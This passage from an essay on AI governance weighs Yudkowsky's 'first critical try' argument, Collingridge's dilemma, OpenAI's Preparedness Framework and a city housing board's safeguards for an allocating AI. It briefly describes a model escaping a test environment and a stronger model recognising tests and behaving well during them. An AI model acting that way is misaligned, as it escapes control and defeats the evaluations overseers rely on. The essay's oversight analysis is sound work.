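Another reply is that some dangers are so large that people would get no second chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of the view that AI could destroy humanity, argues that developers must align a sufficiently powerful AI on their first critical try. Christiano agreed in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), but objected that people can still learn from experiments and failures before that attempt. Similarly, a surgeon who has only one chance to perform a new operation on a patient can practise it elsewhere first.

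OpenAI's troubles in 2026 fit this description. When a model escapes a weak test environment, engineers can see how it got out while they can still shut it down. What they learn applies to a stronger model only if that model would fail in similar ways, and a stronger model may also recognise a test and behave well during it. Earlier experiments can therefore make the critical attempt more likely to succeed, but somebody has to judge beforehand whether the odds are good enough.

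### Too early or too late

Collingridge's dilemma applies to the rules for AI as well as to the technology. Rules written early may address the wrong harm, but later ones have to displace existing habits, contracts and companies. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, says that governments are tempted to put off acting when they are uncertain, and that delay is also risky.

Early rules can also stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against labeling a whole field such as insurance "high-risk", because it contains both life-changing decisions and harmless tasks such as reading scanned forms. Governments have corrected premature rules before. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that the United States restricted exports of encryption software for fear of helping criminals. Court rulings and executive action later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became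 the basis of online banking.

The board can ease the dilemma by keeping its arrangements easy to change while it learns. It could confine the AI to one district, avoid a long contract with the supplier, and let the AI into a second district only after inspecting results from the first. This also slows the growth of the dependence that makes an AI hard to remove. The approach resolves the dilemma for effects that appear within months, but only eases it for slower ones. If an effect takes eight years to appear, waiting for it would deny the rest of the city any benefit for eight years.

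### Making a promise to revise credible

An overseer can promise to revise its rules and then find reasons not to. Most of the adaptive management plans that Walters reviewed never led to an experiment. The promise is more credible if the overseer names in advance the evidence that would force a change.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases the safeguards a model needs on how dangerous its capabilities are. A model that reaches the "High" threshold must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. OpenAI cited the "Critical" threshold when it slowed down in August, so the written rule had some effect. By 11 September, as Siddiqui notes, the company had launched GPT-6 Astra. The framework allows this if the model proves less dangerous than feared or its safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI judges both itself. Its leaders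 can also reject its safety advisers' recommendations, although a board committee oversees those decisions.

The housing board could adopt a stricter rule: if the average wait for disabled applicants exceeds 14 months in two consecutive reports, the AI automatically loses its authority to allot flats without an officer's signature until the board votes to restore it. A disability charity would provide the figure so that neither the AI nor its supplier could adjust it. Canada had no such rule when its minister cut the cod quota far less than the scientists' advice implied.

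A trigger covers only harms that someone has thought of, so the AI's permissions could also expire every year unless the board renews them after an inspection. The board would then have to decide whether to renew them even when no figure had changed, though members could still approve the renewal without reading anything.

The board also needs the power to withdraw the AI. That takes trained officers, up-to-date files outside the supplier's control and a contract that lets the city leave. The board should be able to withdraw just part of the AI too, because a board that can only switch everything off will hesitate to do so.

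A developer that stops alone may fall behind its competitors, which discourages withdrawal. Agreed limits could reduce that risk, provided rivals can check each other's measurements. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September is good evidence that a leading developer will stop briefly after an alarming incident, but weak evidence that it would stop for a year while its rivals carried on.
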